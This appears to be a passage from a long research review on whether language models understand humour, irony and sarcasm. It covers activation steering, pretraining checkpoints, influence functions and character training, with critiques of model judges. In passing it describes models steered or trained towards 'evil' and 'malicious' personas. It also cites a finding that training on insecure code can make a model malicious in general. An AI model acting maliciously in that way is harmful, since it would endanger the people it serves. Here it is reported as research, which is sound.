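The change improved humour more than any other trait that used the same heads. (For hallucination in Qwen, the researchers steered three different heads in layer 19.) In the other version of the figure, which shows the same pattern, Qwen's humour score rises from 17.8 to 60.7. Subtracting the humour direction at the three heads also suppressed humour almost completely in both models, even when they were instructed to make jokes.

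The direction therefore affects answers to questions that weren't used to compute it, which is consistent with both explanations. The scores don't show whether the answers contained funny jokes. Passionate answers scored above 80 in all four columns of the table, perhaps because enthusiasm is largely a matter of tone. Humour was harder to add without damaging the text. This may be because humour requires more than tone, but training a model to be serious could also have this effect.

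The researchers also switched off high-scoring heads in Qwen while instructing it to show a trait. Trait scores fell sharply, but switching off random heads made little difference. However, they removed heads from layers 20, 15 and 19 in turn, so this result doesn't show that the three heads in layer 20 are solely responsible for the drop. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, they found similar heads in several layers instead of one.

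### What the shared heads could mean

If the same heads matter for evil, passionate and humorous answers, they are not specific to humour and may control style in general. Switching them off left coherence and general knowledge almost unchanged, so they seem to affect the model's style more than its knowledge. If so, the steering results support the explanation that the model's humour comes from imitated style.

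But the same heads can carry different content for different traits. Each head outputs a long list of numbers, and the researchers added a different direction for each trait. The humorous direction might contain information about jokes, and the evil direction information about harm, even though both pass through the same three heads. To help tell whether the content is shared, the researchers could add each of the six directions in turn and score every answer for all six traits. If the evil direction also made answers more humorous, the heads would seem to control departures from the usual assistant manner in general. If each direction raised only its own trait, the heads would carry something specific to that trait, which could still be a specific style.

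The researchers computed every trait's direction by comparing an instruction to play a character with an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so the three heads may instead carry information from the system prompt about which character to play. If so, an instruction to be funny would have no effect with the heads switched off, but the model would still have everything it has learned about humour.

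A tester could check this by switching off the same heads and asking the model whether the sentence about the cartographer's marriage or the one about the plumber's is a joke. If the model still chose correctly, the heads would matter for adopting a humorous character, and the model's representation of puns would have to be elsewhere.

### Steering irony and metaphor across languages

Wording differs between languages, so computing a direction in one language and applying it in another is a stricter test. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, using English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. They studied metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, but had no suitable sarcasm data for Spanish or German.

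For each figure of speech in each language, the researchers took up to 500 human-labelled examples and an equal number of literal image captions. The direction was the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last token of each text. They added this direction to the model's activations while it read a new caption in another language and a request to continue the sentence. The request did not mention irony or any other figure of speech. A model judge decided whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech. On 800 outputs from Qwen3-8B in English and Chinese, the judge's decisions matched a human annotator's 93.5 per cent of the time.

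Across 408 combinations of model, figure of speech and language pair, steering raised the share of outputs with the intended figure of speech from 12.1 to 20.4 per cent on average.

| Figure of speech | Without steering (%) | With a direction from another language (%) | Statistically significant increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2 | 49.4 | 93 of 120 |
| Idiom | 5.8 | 11.4 | 72 of 120 |
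| Irony | 2.6 | 7.7 | 58 of 120 |
| Sarcasm | 1.3 | 2.3 | 10 of 48 |

Metaphor rose by 17.2 percentage points, irony by 5.1 and sarcasm by 1.0. In relative terms, irony rose more than metaphor, becoming about three times as common. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between models. When Liu and colleagues steered English text with the average irony direction from the other five languages, irony rose by 30.8 points in Qwen3-32B, 3.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.8 in Llama, and fell by 0.8 in Ministral.

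The low figures for sarcasm may partly reflect the task. On the echo account, an ironic speaker needs a thought to reject, and a caption about a kitchen or a skateboarder offers few, whereas a model can add a metaphor to almost any scene. A weak response to steering also doesn't mean the model can't produce a figure of speech. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B in English for the intended figure of speech, it produced one 62.5 per cent of the time, averaged over all four types. Steering with English directions produced one 21.9 per cent of the time.

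Adding a direction computed from Chinese irony made English text more ironic, which should not happen if the direction stood only for Chinese words and set phrases. The model must therefore represent something that the two languages share. As a further test, the researchers divided each language's direction into a part that matched the average of the other languages and a remainder. Steering with the remainder worked less well than steering with the full direction in all 24 combinations of model and language. Random directions of the same strength had little effect, so the gains didn't come from merely disturbing the model.

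Style can cross languages too, so what the languages share need not be a concept of irony. Many of the irony examples were social media posts, while the literal examples were captions, so the direction may partly represent the difference between an opinionated post and a neutral description. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that genre and register may play a part. In one of their published outputs, a Chinese irony direction led Ministral to continue a caption about a woman on the phone with "*Great*" and a remark about how much she loves an "urgent" matter. No Chinese wording carried over, but "great" and "love" are among the most familiar signs of irony in English, so the direction could have triggered a stock English pattern.

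Two further tests by the same researchers gave mixed results. In one, they replaced the captions with literal examples from the same collections as the figurative ones, which should remove much of the difference in genre. They steered within each language and prompted the models with other text. For Qwen3-8B, the gain for irony rose from 2.3 to 13.5 points, so genre can't explain the whole gain. For Llama, the gain stayed close to zero.

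In the other test, they steered English and Chinese text with directions for the wrong figures of speech, for example using the directions for metaphor, idiom and sarcasm to produce irony. The right directions raised the average rate by 9.2 points and the wrong ones by 6.7, so nearly three quarters of the effect came from something the four figures share, such as a general move away from literal description. For Llama and Ministral, the right directions worked almost no better than the wrong ones.

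The clearest evidence concerns metaphor. The researchers had a model write 50 pairs of sentences in each language with nearly the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally." Shifting Qwen3-8B's activations along a direction derived from the Chinese pairs raised the share of English outputs with a metaphor from 30 to 83 per cent. Nobody appears to have done the same for irony. Suitable pairs would use the same words ironically and sincerely, like Mary's "Lovely weather" in a downpour and in sunshine. If a direction from such pairs in Chinese produced irony in English, differences in wording and genre could not explain the result.

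### Incoherent text and generous judges

Strong steering often ruins the text. Izawa and colleagues published Qwen's answers to a question about recycling at five strengths, with instructions to be humorous in every case. They steered the residual stream, and the judge gave these scores:

| Strength (α) | Humour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
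| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

The unsteered answer attempts a joke by comparing handing in an old smartphone to a burial at sea. All four steered answers begin with "Oh". At the highest steering strength, the answer is mostly the word "like" repeated dozens of times, but the judge gave it more than half marks for humour. The textbook describes trait expression as rising steadily with strength, but here it peaks at a strength of 1.0 and then falls.

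The judge's instructions help to explain the high scores. They tell the judge to count jokes, puns and "a generally playful tone" as humour, so an answer can score well without a joke. People who compared outputs noticed that incoherent humorous answers often had whole words in capitals. If the judge treats such features as signs of playfulness, it will reward the surface markers we would expect from imitated style.

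Izawa and colleagues compared the judge with people. Three annotators each chose the more humorous answer in ten pairs, and they agreed with the judge in 29 of 30 cases. But one answer in each pair had a humour score above 80 and the other a score between 10 and 30. The annotators were also non-native speakers of English. The comparison shows that the judge can tell a playful answer from a serious one, which is much easier than telling a good joke from a failed one.

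Standard tests may not detect the damage to the text, so a tester has to read the outputs. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5 per cent for five of the six traits, even at strengths that made the text incoherent.

Steering a model more strongly doesn't necessarily produce more of the trait. Liu and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards sarcasm in English at four strengths. At most 1 per cent of the outputs were sarcastic at any strength, while average coherence fell from 4.00 to 0.39 on a scale of 0 to 4. In their main cross-lingual tests, the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs with coherence below 2 rose from 1.5 to 20.9 per cent.

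### Effects that vary or reverse

Steering can work on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect in many cases. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering in Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour. None of the sets tested humour, and choosing an answer differs from writing a joke, but a humour study should also report how often steering has the opposite effect.

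The wording of the prompts also changed the directions. Braun and colleagues computed directions for each behaviour from seven types of prompt. The cosine similarity between two directions for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. The directions from all seven types still steered about equally well on average. A model may therefore have no single "humour direction" that every method will find.

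They could partly predict which behaviours would respond to steering. Steering worked best when the difference between each positive example and its negative partner pointed in nearly the same direction as the average difference. In the made-up example above, the differences for the two questions are (1, 0, −1) and (3, −2, 1), and their cosine similarities to *v* are 0.63 and 0.96. A tester can make this calculation for humour before steering. If the differences for puns point in similar directions to one another but not to those for satire, one average direction will represent neither well, and the tester should compute separate ones.

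If changing a model's activations fails to make it more humorous, that is weak evidence against the explanation that its humour comes from internal concepts. The model may represent humour through several directions, or in a form that adding a fixed vector can't change.

### A more convincing experiment

A better study would compute the direction from working jokes and broken versions of them, which would have nearly the same tone and vocabulary, rather than from instructions to be funny. The tester would compute the direction using only puns, then test it on other kinds of humour as well. For comparison, the tester would also try random directions of the same length and a direction for cheerfulness. If the cheerfulness direction worked just as well, the result would be little evidence that the first direction represents humour.

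The tester would remove exclamation marks, emoji, capitals and openings such as "Oh" from every output, then ask people to rate the outputs without telling them which came from a steered model. The raters would say whether each output contains a joke, whether the joke works and how funny it is, because a question about playfulness alone would favour outputs that only sound playful. If steering raised the share of outputs with a working joke from 20 to 35 per cent, the tester would need about 140 steered and 140 ordinary outputs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

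The tester would also search for earlier copies of the jokes. If steering makes a model recite an existing joke more often, such as the one about the scarecrow, it has made the model more likely to joke, but this isn't evidence that the model can construct a joke.

For models with accessible probabilities, a more precise test is possible. The tester gives the model an unfinished pun and measures how steering changes the probability of particular endings. These are three informative cases:

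| Opening | Ending | What the ending lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "The cartographer's marriage fell apart. Too much…" | "projection" | Nothing: it fits both maps and marriage |
| "The cartographer's marriage fell apart. Too much…" | "longitude" | A meaning that explains the divorce |
| "The plumber's marriage fell apart. Too much…" | "projection" | A connection with the plumber's trade |

If the direction only activates the template of a tradesman and a term from his trade, steering should raise the probability of "longitude" after "cartographer" about as much as that of "projection". If it only makes well-known punning words more likely, "projection" should become more likely after both openings. The concept explanation predicts a larger increase for "projection" after "cartographer" than for "longitude" after "cartographer" or "projection" after the other opening. If steering made the punning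 ending four times as likely and the other two only 1.5 times as likely, and this difference held across many new puns, it would be hard to explain by tone.

Finally, the tester would run the removal test with the same direction. If the direction passed all these tests, the tester could then use it on earlier checkpoints to find out when it began to affect the model's writing.

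## Finding when and from what texts humour is learned in pretraining

Steering a series of checkpoints shows roughly when a direction begins to affect what a model writes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) did this for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. The main model was OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish its checkpoints and training text.

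### Steering 17 checkpoints

The researchers chose 17 checkpoints, most of them early, from 4.2 billion tokens to the end of pretraining at about 6.1 trillion. They had to adapt the usual method for persona vectors because a model that has only been pretrained doesn't reliably follow instructions. They gave the model a description of a character called Alex, who either sees a joke in everything or regards humour as a distraction, instead of telling it to be funny. The model then continued an unfinished sentence, such as "If Alex was asked to explain how a computer works". Twenty such openings and five versions of the description gave 100 continuations per trait.

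GPT-4.1-mini again served as the judge of trait and coherence. The researchers kept only continuations that passed 50 out of 100 on both scores, and took the difference between the average activations for the two versions of Alex. They then steered the same checkpoint with

h′ = h + cμv/‖v‖

Here μ is the average size of the activations at that layer, so *c* sets the steering strength as a fraction of that size. Activations change a lot in size during pretraining, so without this scaling, adding a vector of the same size would have a strong effect at one checkpoint and a weak one at another. The test used 20 new openings with ten continuations each. The result is the average trait score with steering minus the average without it. Random directions of the same strength had little effect, as did directions computed after shuffling the labels.

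### Humour came later than the other traits

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that persona vectors form within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens, but this is true only of the other three traits, not of humour. At 13 billion tokens, OLMo produced no usable text that the judge rated as humorous, so the researchers couldn't compute a humour direction. They first obtained one at 21 billion tokens, and write that humour "barely emerges by the end of pretraining".

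The table gives the increase in trait score at some of the checkpoints. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Tokens of pretraining | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 9.7 | 12.1 | 16.9 | No direction |
| 84 billion | 18.6 | (7.6) | 25.6 | 5.3 |
| 1.2 trillion | 16.6 | 22.1 | 31.5 | (2.1) |
| 3.0 trillion | 17.6 | 13.6 | 25.4 | 8.2 |
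| 5.9 trillion | 19.0 | 30.4 | 32.0 | 8.9 |
| 6.1 trillion (end) | 16.5 | 16.2 | 38.1 | 5.3 |

The humour figures are noisy. Steering added as many points at 84 billion tokens, 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining, as it did at the end, but the effect was smaller at the next checkpoint. The increase averaged 2.2 points over the nine measurements up to 1.2 trillion tokens and 7.0 points over the last four. The published p-values don't allow for repeated testing. A Bonferroni correction for the 13 humour measurements lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. None of the results before 3 trillion tokens would then be significant, while the later ones would pass or come very close. The direction therefore seems to have begun to work reliably only between about 1.2 and 3 trillion tokens.

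Humour is harder to compare with the other traits because the researchers steered it at a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.5 and used a different layer. They chose these settings to keep the text coherent, but the weaker steering could explain part of the gap. It can't explain the growth over time, because the settings for humour stayed the same at every checkpoint.

The judge's definition of humour again included a playful tone. One steered continuation from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens is about how a refrigerator keeps things cold. A woman smiles and says that there is ice in the freezer, and the narrator thinks that this must be a joke. The judge gave it 39.6 for humour, although it contains no joke. At this stage the direction may have represented talk about joking, like some of the features in GPT-2 small.

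### Two explanations for the delay

Moskvoretskii and colleagues think humour comes late because it requires pragmatic competence, the ability to work out what people mean in context, which the model is still acquiring. They add that traits appear earlier when they are more common and simpler in the training text. This is plausible, but they don't report how often each trait occurs there.

The method could also give too late a date, because it only works on a model that can already write humorous text. A model might distinguish jokes from other text as it reads long before it can write one about a computer in the character of Alex. The researchers accept this and treat their dates as the latest by which a representation had formed. Their data contain a sign of this problem, because they obtained a humour direction at 21 and 29 billion tokens, failed to get one at 38 billion, and succeeded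 again at 42 billion. The failure more likely happened because too few continuations passed the filter than because the representation disappeared and came back.

The format of the text may matter too. For evil, the researchers also computed directions from dialogues and short stories. These had cosine similarities below 0.5 with the direction based on descriptions of Alex, but each direction made text in the other formats more evil. They didn't repeat this for humour, but an early checkpoint might write humour more easily in a familiar format, such as a list of riddles, than in a passage about what Alex would say.

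A second model, Apertus-8B, complicates the first explanation. Its earliest available checkpoint is at 210 billion tokens, 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining. Humour was generally easier to steer in Apertus than in OLMo, although Apertus seldom wrote humorous continuations when prompted until its last checkpoints. The researchers show this in a graph but leave humour out of their tables for Apertus, so the size of the difference is unclear. Still, the result suggests that a model can have a usable humour direction even if it rarely writes humour when prompted. It also suggests that the weak effect in OLMo may come from that model's training text or the steering settings rather than from humour in general.

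A test that doesn't require the model to write anything would help to separate the two explanations. The tester gives each checkpoint the unfinished puns from the previous section and computes

R = [P(projection | cartographer) / P(longitude | cartographer)] ÷ [P(projection | plumber) / P(longitude | plumber)]

Each P is the probability of an ending given the opening about that profession. If a model only adds up how well a word fits the profession and how well it fits a failed marriage, R should average about 1 over many puns, provided that the control words fit the profession as closely as the punning words do. A higher R means that the model gives the punning word extra probability for fitting both at once. If R rose above 1 within the first 10 billion tokens, the late date for humour would be a product of the method. If R stayed near 1 until 3 trillion tokens, the model would really have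 learned humour late.

The same approach could test whether unrelated formats improve at about the same checkpoint, as they should under the concept explanation. A tester could compute R for puns and, for irony, measure how much more probability the model assigns to a grumpy reply to "Lovely weather" in a downpour than in sunshine. If the two measures rose together, that would suggest a shared ability, although general progress in language could also raise both. The tester would therefore need to compare them with a measure that involves neither puns nor irony, such as accuracy on ordinary reading questions.

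### What the assistant inherits

People mostly use models after post-training, so it matters whether the humour learned in pretraining survives it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that it largely does. They say that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting a story or a forum thread requires modelling the people in it, and that post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, including its "sense of humor". If so, an assistant with dry humour would draw on what the model learned from dry people and characters.

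Marks and colleagues note that the features Templeton and colleagues found for human sarcasm also made the assistant sarcastic when added to its activations. Sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model also usually still work after post-training, which suggests that the model keeps many of its representations. However, Marks and colleagues warn that inherited representations may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, current methods would overstate how much a model reuses from pretraining.

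Commenting on *the persona selection model* (2026) on the web forum LessWrong, one reader objected that most of the evidence would have fitted the theory equally well if the results had been the opposite. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general, and the theory's explanation is that malicious people write such code. But if the model had stayed harmless, the reader argued, a supporter could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning beginners. Another commenter, apparently a co-author, replied that the training examples looked deliberately harmful. This commenter also cited a case that is harder to explain both ways, in which a model trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century. The reader agreed about this case but still wanted predictions made in advance.

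Steering the finished assistant with directions from the pretrained model comes closer to such a prediction, because the theory implies that it should work. (Results from training on stories, which a later section covers, may conflict with the theory.) Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran this test at three stages of post-training and concluded that alignment draws on traits already present instead of building new ones. The humour results support them only weakly:

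| Model steered | Humour gain, own direction | Humour gain, direction from end of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 23.3 | 6.4 |
| After training on preferences | 11.0 | 3.2 |
| Finished assistant | 8.6 | 1.2 |

In the finished assistant, the humour direction from the end of pretraining had 13 per cent of the effect of the assistant's own humour direction, compared with 58 per cent for evil and 35 per cent for sycophancy. Humour directions from before 3 trillion tokens raised the assistant's humour score by less than half a point out of 100. Early directions generally still work after post-training, but those for humour have too little effect to be useful.

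Post-training may have changed how OLMo represents humour. A simpler possibility is that the pretraining directions reflect text about Alex, while the assistant answers in a chat format. Computing both directions from the same human-written jokes would remove this difference.

The persona selection model is compatible with both explanations of humour. A model could simulate a joker by using a joker's stock phrases, but it could simulate an ironic speaker more accurately by keeping track of what she believes. In an example story from Marks and colleagues, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model has to distinguish David's plans from what Linda knows about them. Mary's remark about the weather requires a similar distinction.

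### Estimating which texts mattered

The surest way to learn what a training text contributed is to remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. Nobody can afford to do this for every text in a large corpus. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. If φ is a quantity of interest, such as the model's loss on the cartographer pun (a measure of how improbable the model finds it), the influence of a training text *z* is

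I(z, φ) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on *z*. The symbol ∇ marks a gradient, the rate at which a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian, H, describes how the training loss curves, and its inverse converts the gradient of the loss on *z* into an estimated change in the parameters. The formula estimates how φ would change if *z* counted for slightly more in training. A strongly negative value means that *z* made the pun more probable.

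Koh and Liang introduced influence functions to machine learning in 2017. Grosse and others extended them to large language models in 2023 and reported that influential texts tend to share words with the query in small models, but are more often related to it in meaning in larger ones. Researchers have since used influence functions to study reasoning and factual recall, according to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies them to grammar.

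For the cartographer pun, the style explanation predicts that the most influential texts will share its wording or template, while the concept explanation predicts that they will include puns on quite different words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that influence methods favour surface matches. In one of these, a simple search for shared words traced facts as well as influence methods did, or better. A list of texts about maps and divorce would therefore be weak evidence for the style explanation, because the method tends to produce such lists anyway. A list of puns that share no words with the query would be stronger evidence for the concept explanation.

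To reduce this bias, Kowal and colleagues replaced φ with the model's activation along a direction, such as a persona vector. The calculation then estimates which texts strengthened a trait rather than which made one sentence more probable. They tested it on evil and sycophancy in two models they had fine-tuned on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples. Removing the examples their method ranked as most influential and retraining reduced the trait more than doing the same with ordinary influence functions. For one answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law, ordinary influence functions pointed to topics such as legal terms and tax relief, while the new method pointed to crime and historical oppression.

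With a humour direction, the same method might find jokes where ordinary influence functions find articles about maps. The result would depend on the direction, so the tester should first check it with the steering tests.

Computing time is another obstacle. Scoring 1,000 examples took Kowal and colleagues almost 20 minutes with either method, not counting inverting the Hessian. OLMo 3's pretraining text contains about 3.9 billion documents, which would take one such machine over 140 years at the same speed if the documents were of similar length. A shortcut that only measures how strongly each text activates the direction was 20 times as fast, but it sometimes failed when the training examples had little obvious connection with the trait. A tester would have to work with a sample, or first select texts that might matter.

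Small experiments avoid the problem. *Small edits, large models* (2026) used a newer method called MAGIC, which follows a text's influence through the whole of training. The training set had 236 documents, some of them Wikipedia articles edited by animal-welfare advocates. The researchers trained with the documents in five different orders, and each time the ten documents with the most influence on questions about animal welfare were all advocates' edits. Those edits had no special influence on general questions about the same subjects. A similar experiment on humour could mix jokes with serious texts on the same subjects, then measure which texts help the model with new jokes on other subjects.

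Separating jokes from writing about jokes in the training data would also be useful. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) found that moral judgements in training text shifted a model's reasoning about animals more than concrete descriptions did. Explanations of irony might likewise teach a model more than ironic remarks do, or they might only teach it to talk about irony.

None of these studies traces humour or irony. Moskvoretskii and colleagues leave it to later work to find which parts of the pretraining text shape traits.

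### Elias the lighthouse keeper

A simpler approach is to count words. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from different developers for 20,000 stories, using requests like "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. About half contained a lighthouse, and 26.5 per cent had a character called Elias. One of the models was from the OLMo family, so the researchers could look for these words in OLMo 3's training text.

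| Source | "Elias" per million words | "Lighthouse" per million words |
|---|---|---|
| The models' stories | 2,428 | 3,005 |
| Published novels | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in pretraining text | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in post-training text | 52.7 | 10.1 |

"Elias" was about 600 times as frequent in the models' stories as in the fiction used for pretraining, and 46 times as frequent as in the fiction used for post-training. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training text contained any of the 11 words. The share of stories containing them was 3.0 per cent in the examples of good answers, 8.0 per cent in the preferred answers used for preference training, and 10.9 per cent in the data for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small amount of post-training text had a disproportionate effect. They speculate that training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted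 characters, which are common in the other stories, and so towards safe stories like these.

The counts show where the words are more common but not what caused the habit, because the researchers didn't train a model without those stories. They also couldn't search the training text of the three commercial models.

A tester could apply the same method to jokes by running the copying check on an OLMo model, then counting how often each common joke appears in the text for every stage of training. If the joke the model tells most often were also the most frequent in the pretraining text, ordinary mode collapse could explain why the model repeats it. If the joke were rare there but more common among preferred answers, it would resemble Elias. Either way, the tester would have found the source of one stock joke, the kind of humour the style explanation accounts for best.

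Researchers can't trace a general ability to pun by counting phrases in the training text, because the ability isn't tied to any fixed wording. They could instead pretrain two small models on the same text, but with all question-and-answer jokes removed for one of them. If that model completed new question-and-answer jokes nearly as well as the other, it must have learned to do so from other kinds of text, which would be hard to explain as imitated style. If it failed only on that format, the result would favour the view that models learn separate patterns for each kind of joke.

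## Training a humorous or sarcastic character from a written description

Pretraining new models on edited text is expensive. A cheaper test is to train a finished model using a short description of a sense of humour. If a description that contains no jokes is enough to make the model humorous in many new situations, the model must already be able to connect the description with the behaviour. Developers use this approach, known as character training, to give their assistants a personality. One weakness of character training as evidence about concepts is that developers don't train the model on the description alone.

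### From ten sentences to a sarcastic assistant

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained three small assistants (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on each of 11 characters: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, devoted to human flourishing, and malicious.

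Each character has a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. One line of the sarcastic constitution begins "I frequently use dry humor and deadpan delivery". Other lines describe backhanded compliments and exaggerated answers to obvious questions. The humorous constitution covers playful analogies, gentle teasing and occasional surprises. Neither constitution contains a joke, but both list techniques, which would help a model that had only stored some phrases for each technique.

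For each statement in a constitution, the researchers wrote five prompts and had Llama 3.3 70B generate 45 more, which gave about 500 prompts per constitution. Some invite sarcasm, such as a complaint about traffic, and others don't, such as a request for a strategy to bring peace to a medieval kingdom. The researchers also added general prompts from an existing collection.

Training has two stages. In the distillation stage, a separate teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution in its system prompt and answers every prompt in character. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers by minimising

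loss = −log σ(β [log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

Here *x* is the prompt, *y⁺* is the teacher's answer and *y⁻* is the student's. π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability before training, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. The loss falls as the teacher's answer gains probability relative to the student's.

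The formula doesn't refer to sarcasm, so the student learns whatever distinguishes GLM's in-character answers from the student's own ordinary answers, including GLM's habits of phrasing and layout. Another term in the loss directly rewards the student for making GLM's answers more probable.

In the introspection stage, the researchers give the student the constitution and have it write about itself. It answers ten requests, such as one for a Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. In one conversation, two sarcastic copies discussed watching paint dry in great detail. The researchers then remove the constitution and train the student on the resulting 12,000 texts. For an average character, the two stages together use about 14 million tokens of training data.

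### Telling the model to drop the act

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the character had replaced the assistant's default manner. They added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." to 500 new prompts, then used a classifier to predict which of the 11 characters had written each answer. Characters set only by a system prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training did best on average, and the full method did better than distillation alone. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that models like Qwen have more rigid personalities, which are harder to train out.

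In another test, the original model gave the first answer, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score on those second answers. It also shows how often a model judge found the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those from other methods when the models were not told to stop playing a character.

| Measure, averaged over all characters | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
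|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompt (%) | 89.2 | 93.4 | 56.5 |
| More coherent than steering (%) | 78.4 | 94.4 | 82.1 |

The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which was also the teacher, so it may have favoured writing like its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models for evaluation may introduce circularity. For Gemma, the advantage over a system prompt is about one standard error, too small to count as a difference.

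Staying in character is weak evidence that a model has an internal concept of humour or sarcasm. A person who understands sarcasm can stop when asked, but a model that can't stop has acquired a strong habit, which may consist of stock phrases.

These averages could hide weak results for humour. An independent replication with different characters, *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, does give separate scores for how well the model matched each character:

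| Character | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic Wit | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Warm Humorist | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Empathetic Counselor | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Principled Skeptic | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Curious Scientist | 0.64 | 0.79 |

All five characters finished within 0.03 of one another, so the sarcastic and humorous characters improved more than the sceptic and the scientist mainly because they started lower. The replication attributes their large gains to the difficulty of sarcasm and humour, but the counsellor gained just as much.

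None of these scores measures whether the jokes work, but the examples that Maiya and colleagues chose to publish give some idea. They asked the sarcastic Llama what it most liked to talk about with people. After distillation alone, it made loosely connected remarks about cats and human emotions. After both stages, it mocked the idea that code running on a server has "favorite things". On the echo account this is better irony, because the reply echoes a thought implied by the question and rejects it. However, Llama had already answered that it has no personal preferences before this training, so the training may only have added a sarcastic tone to a standard denial.

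The humorous Llama's haiku shows a limit of distillation, the first training stage. After that stage alone, the model still wrote about snowflakes and winter, as the original model did. After both stages, it compared its thoughts to popcorn, which is playful but not really a joke.

### Jokes from six comic personas

*HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) used descriptions of comic characters to produce varied jokes for training a small model, not to give the model one consistent character. Two teacher models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote jokes as a neurotic, a cynic, an observer, a wordsmith, an optimist and an absurdist. Each persona's instructions describe a technique, and four also name an example to imitate. The cynic, for example, should write like the comedian Ricky Gervais.

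The prompts were 1,200 news headlines and word pairs. The teacher models wrote 24 jokes for each prompt, four per persona, for a total of about 28,800. Llama 3.3 70B compared the jokes in pairs, and the researchers used the results to rank them. They then trained the student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on different selections of the jokes. The training data didn't include the persona descriptions, and in most versions it included only the finished jokes.

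Two model judges compared the versions by choosing the funnier of two jokes for each of 400 new prompts. The ratings below use the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten times as often as losing.

| Version of the student | Training data | Rating, Llama judge | Rating, Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 643 | 703 |
| Trained on examples | Top ten jokes per prompt (12,000) | 1,128 | 1,132 |
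| Then DPO | 6,000 pairs of high- and low-ranked jokes | 1,124 | 1,138 |
| Then weighted training | All 24 jokes per prompt, weighted by rating | 1,071 | 1,080 |
| Trained on examples with reasoning | Top jokes with the teachers' planning notes | 1,085 | 1,106 |
| Trained on examples, then stand-up | 998 more jokes, by one comedian | 666 | 683 |

Training on the top-ranked jokes produced almost all the gain. With the Llama judge, the trained model's rating rose by 485 points, which means it would beat the untrained one about 94 per cent of the time. It also rated above Gemini 2.5 Pro (1,059), but below GPT-5 (1,336) and its own teacher Kimi-K2 (1,260). Adding the teachers' planning notes made the jokes worse in most comparisons, and Ajayi and Mitra found that the student tended to explain its jokes. If the student had learned how jokes work from those notes, we might have expected its jokes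 to improve.

Llama 3.3 70B selected the training jokes and also judged the results, so its scores may partly reflect its own preferences. The Qwen judge, which had no part in selecting jokes, ranked the models similarly, but the evidence from people is weak. Three people compared 60 pairs of jokes, and all three agreed on 31.7 per cent of them, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random votes. The Llama judge matched the majority on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3 per cent). Ajayi and Mitra describe this as well above chance, but random guessing would match at least 35 pairs about one time in eight.

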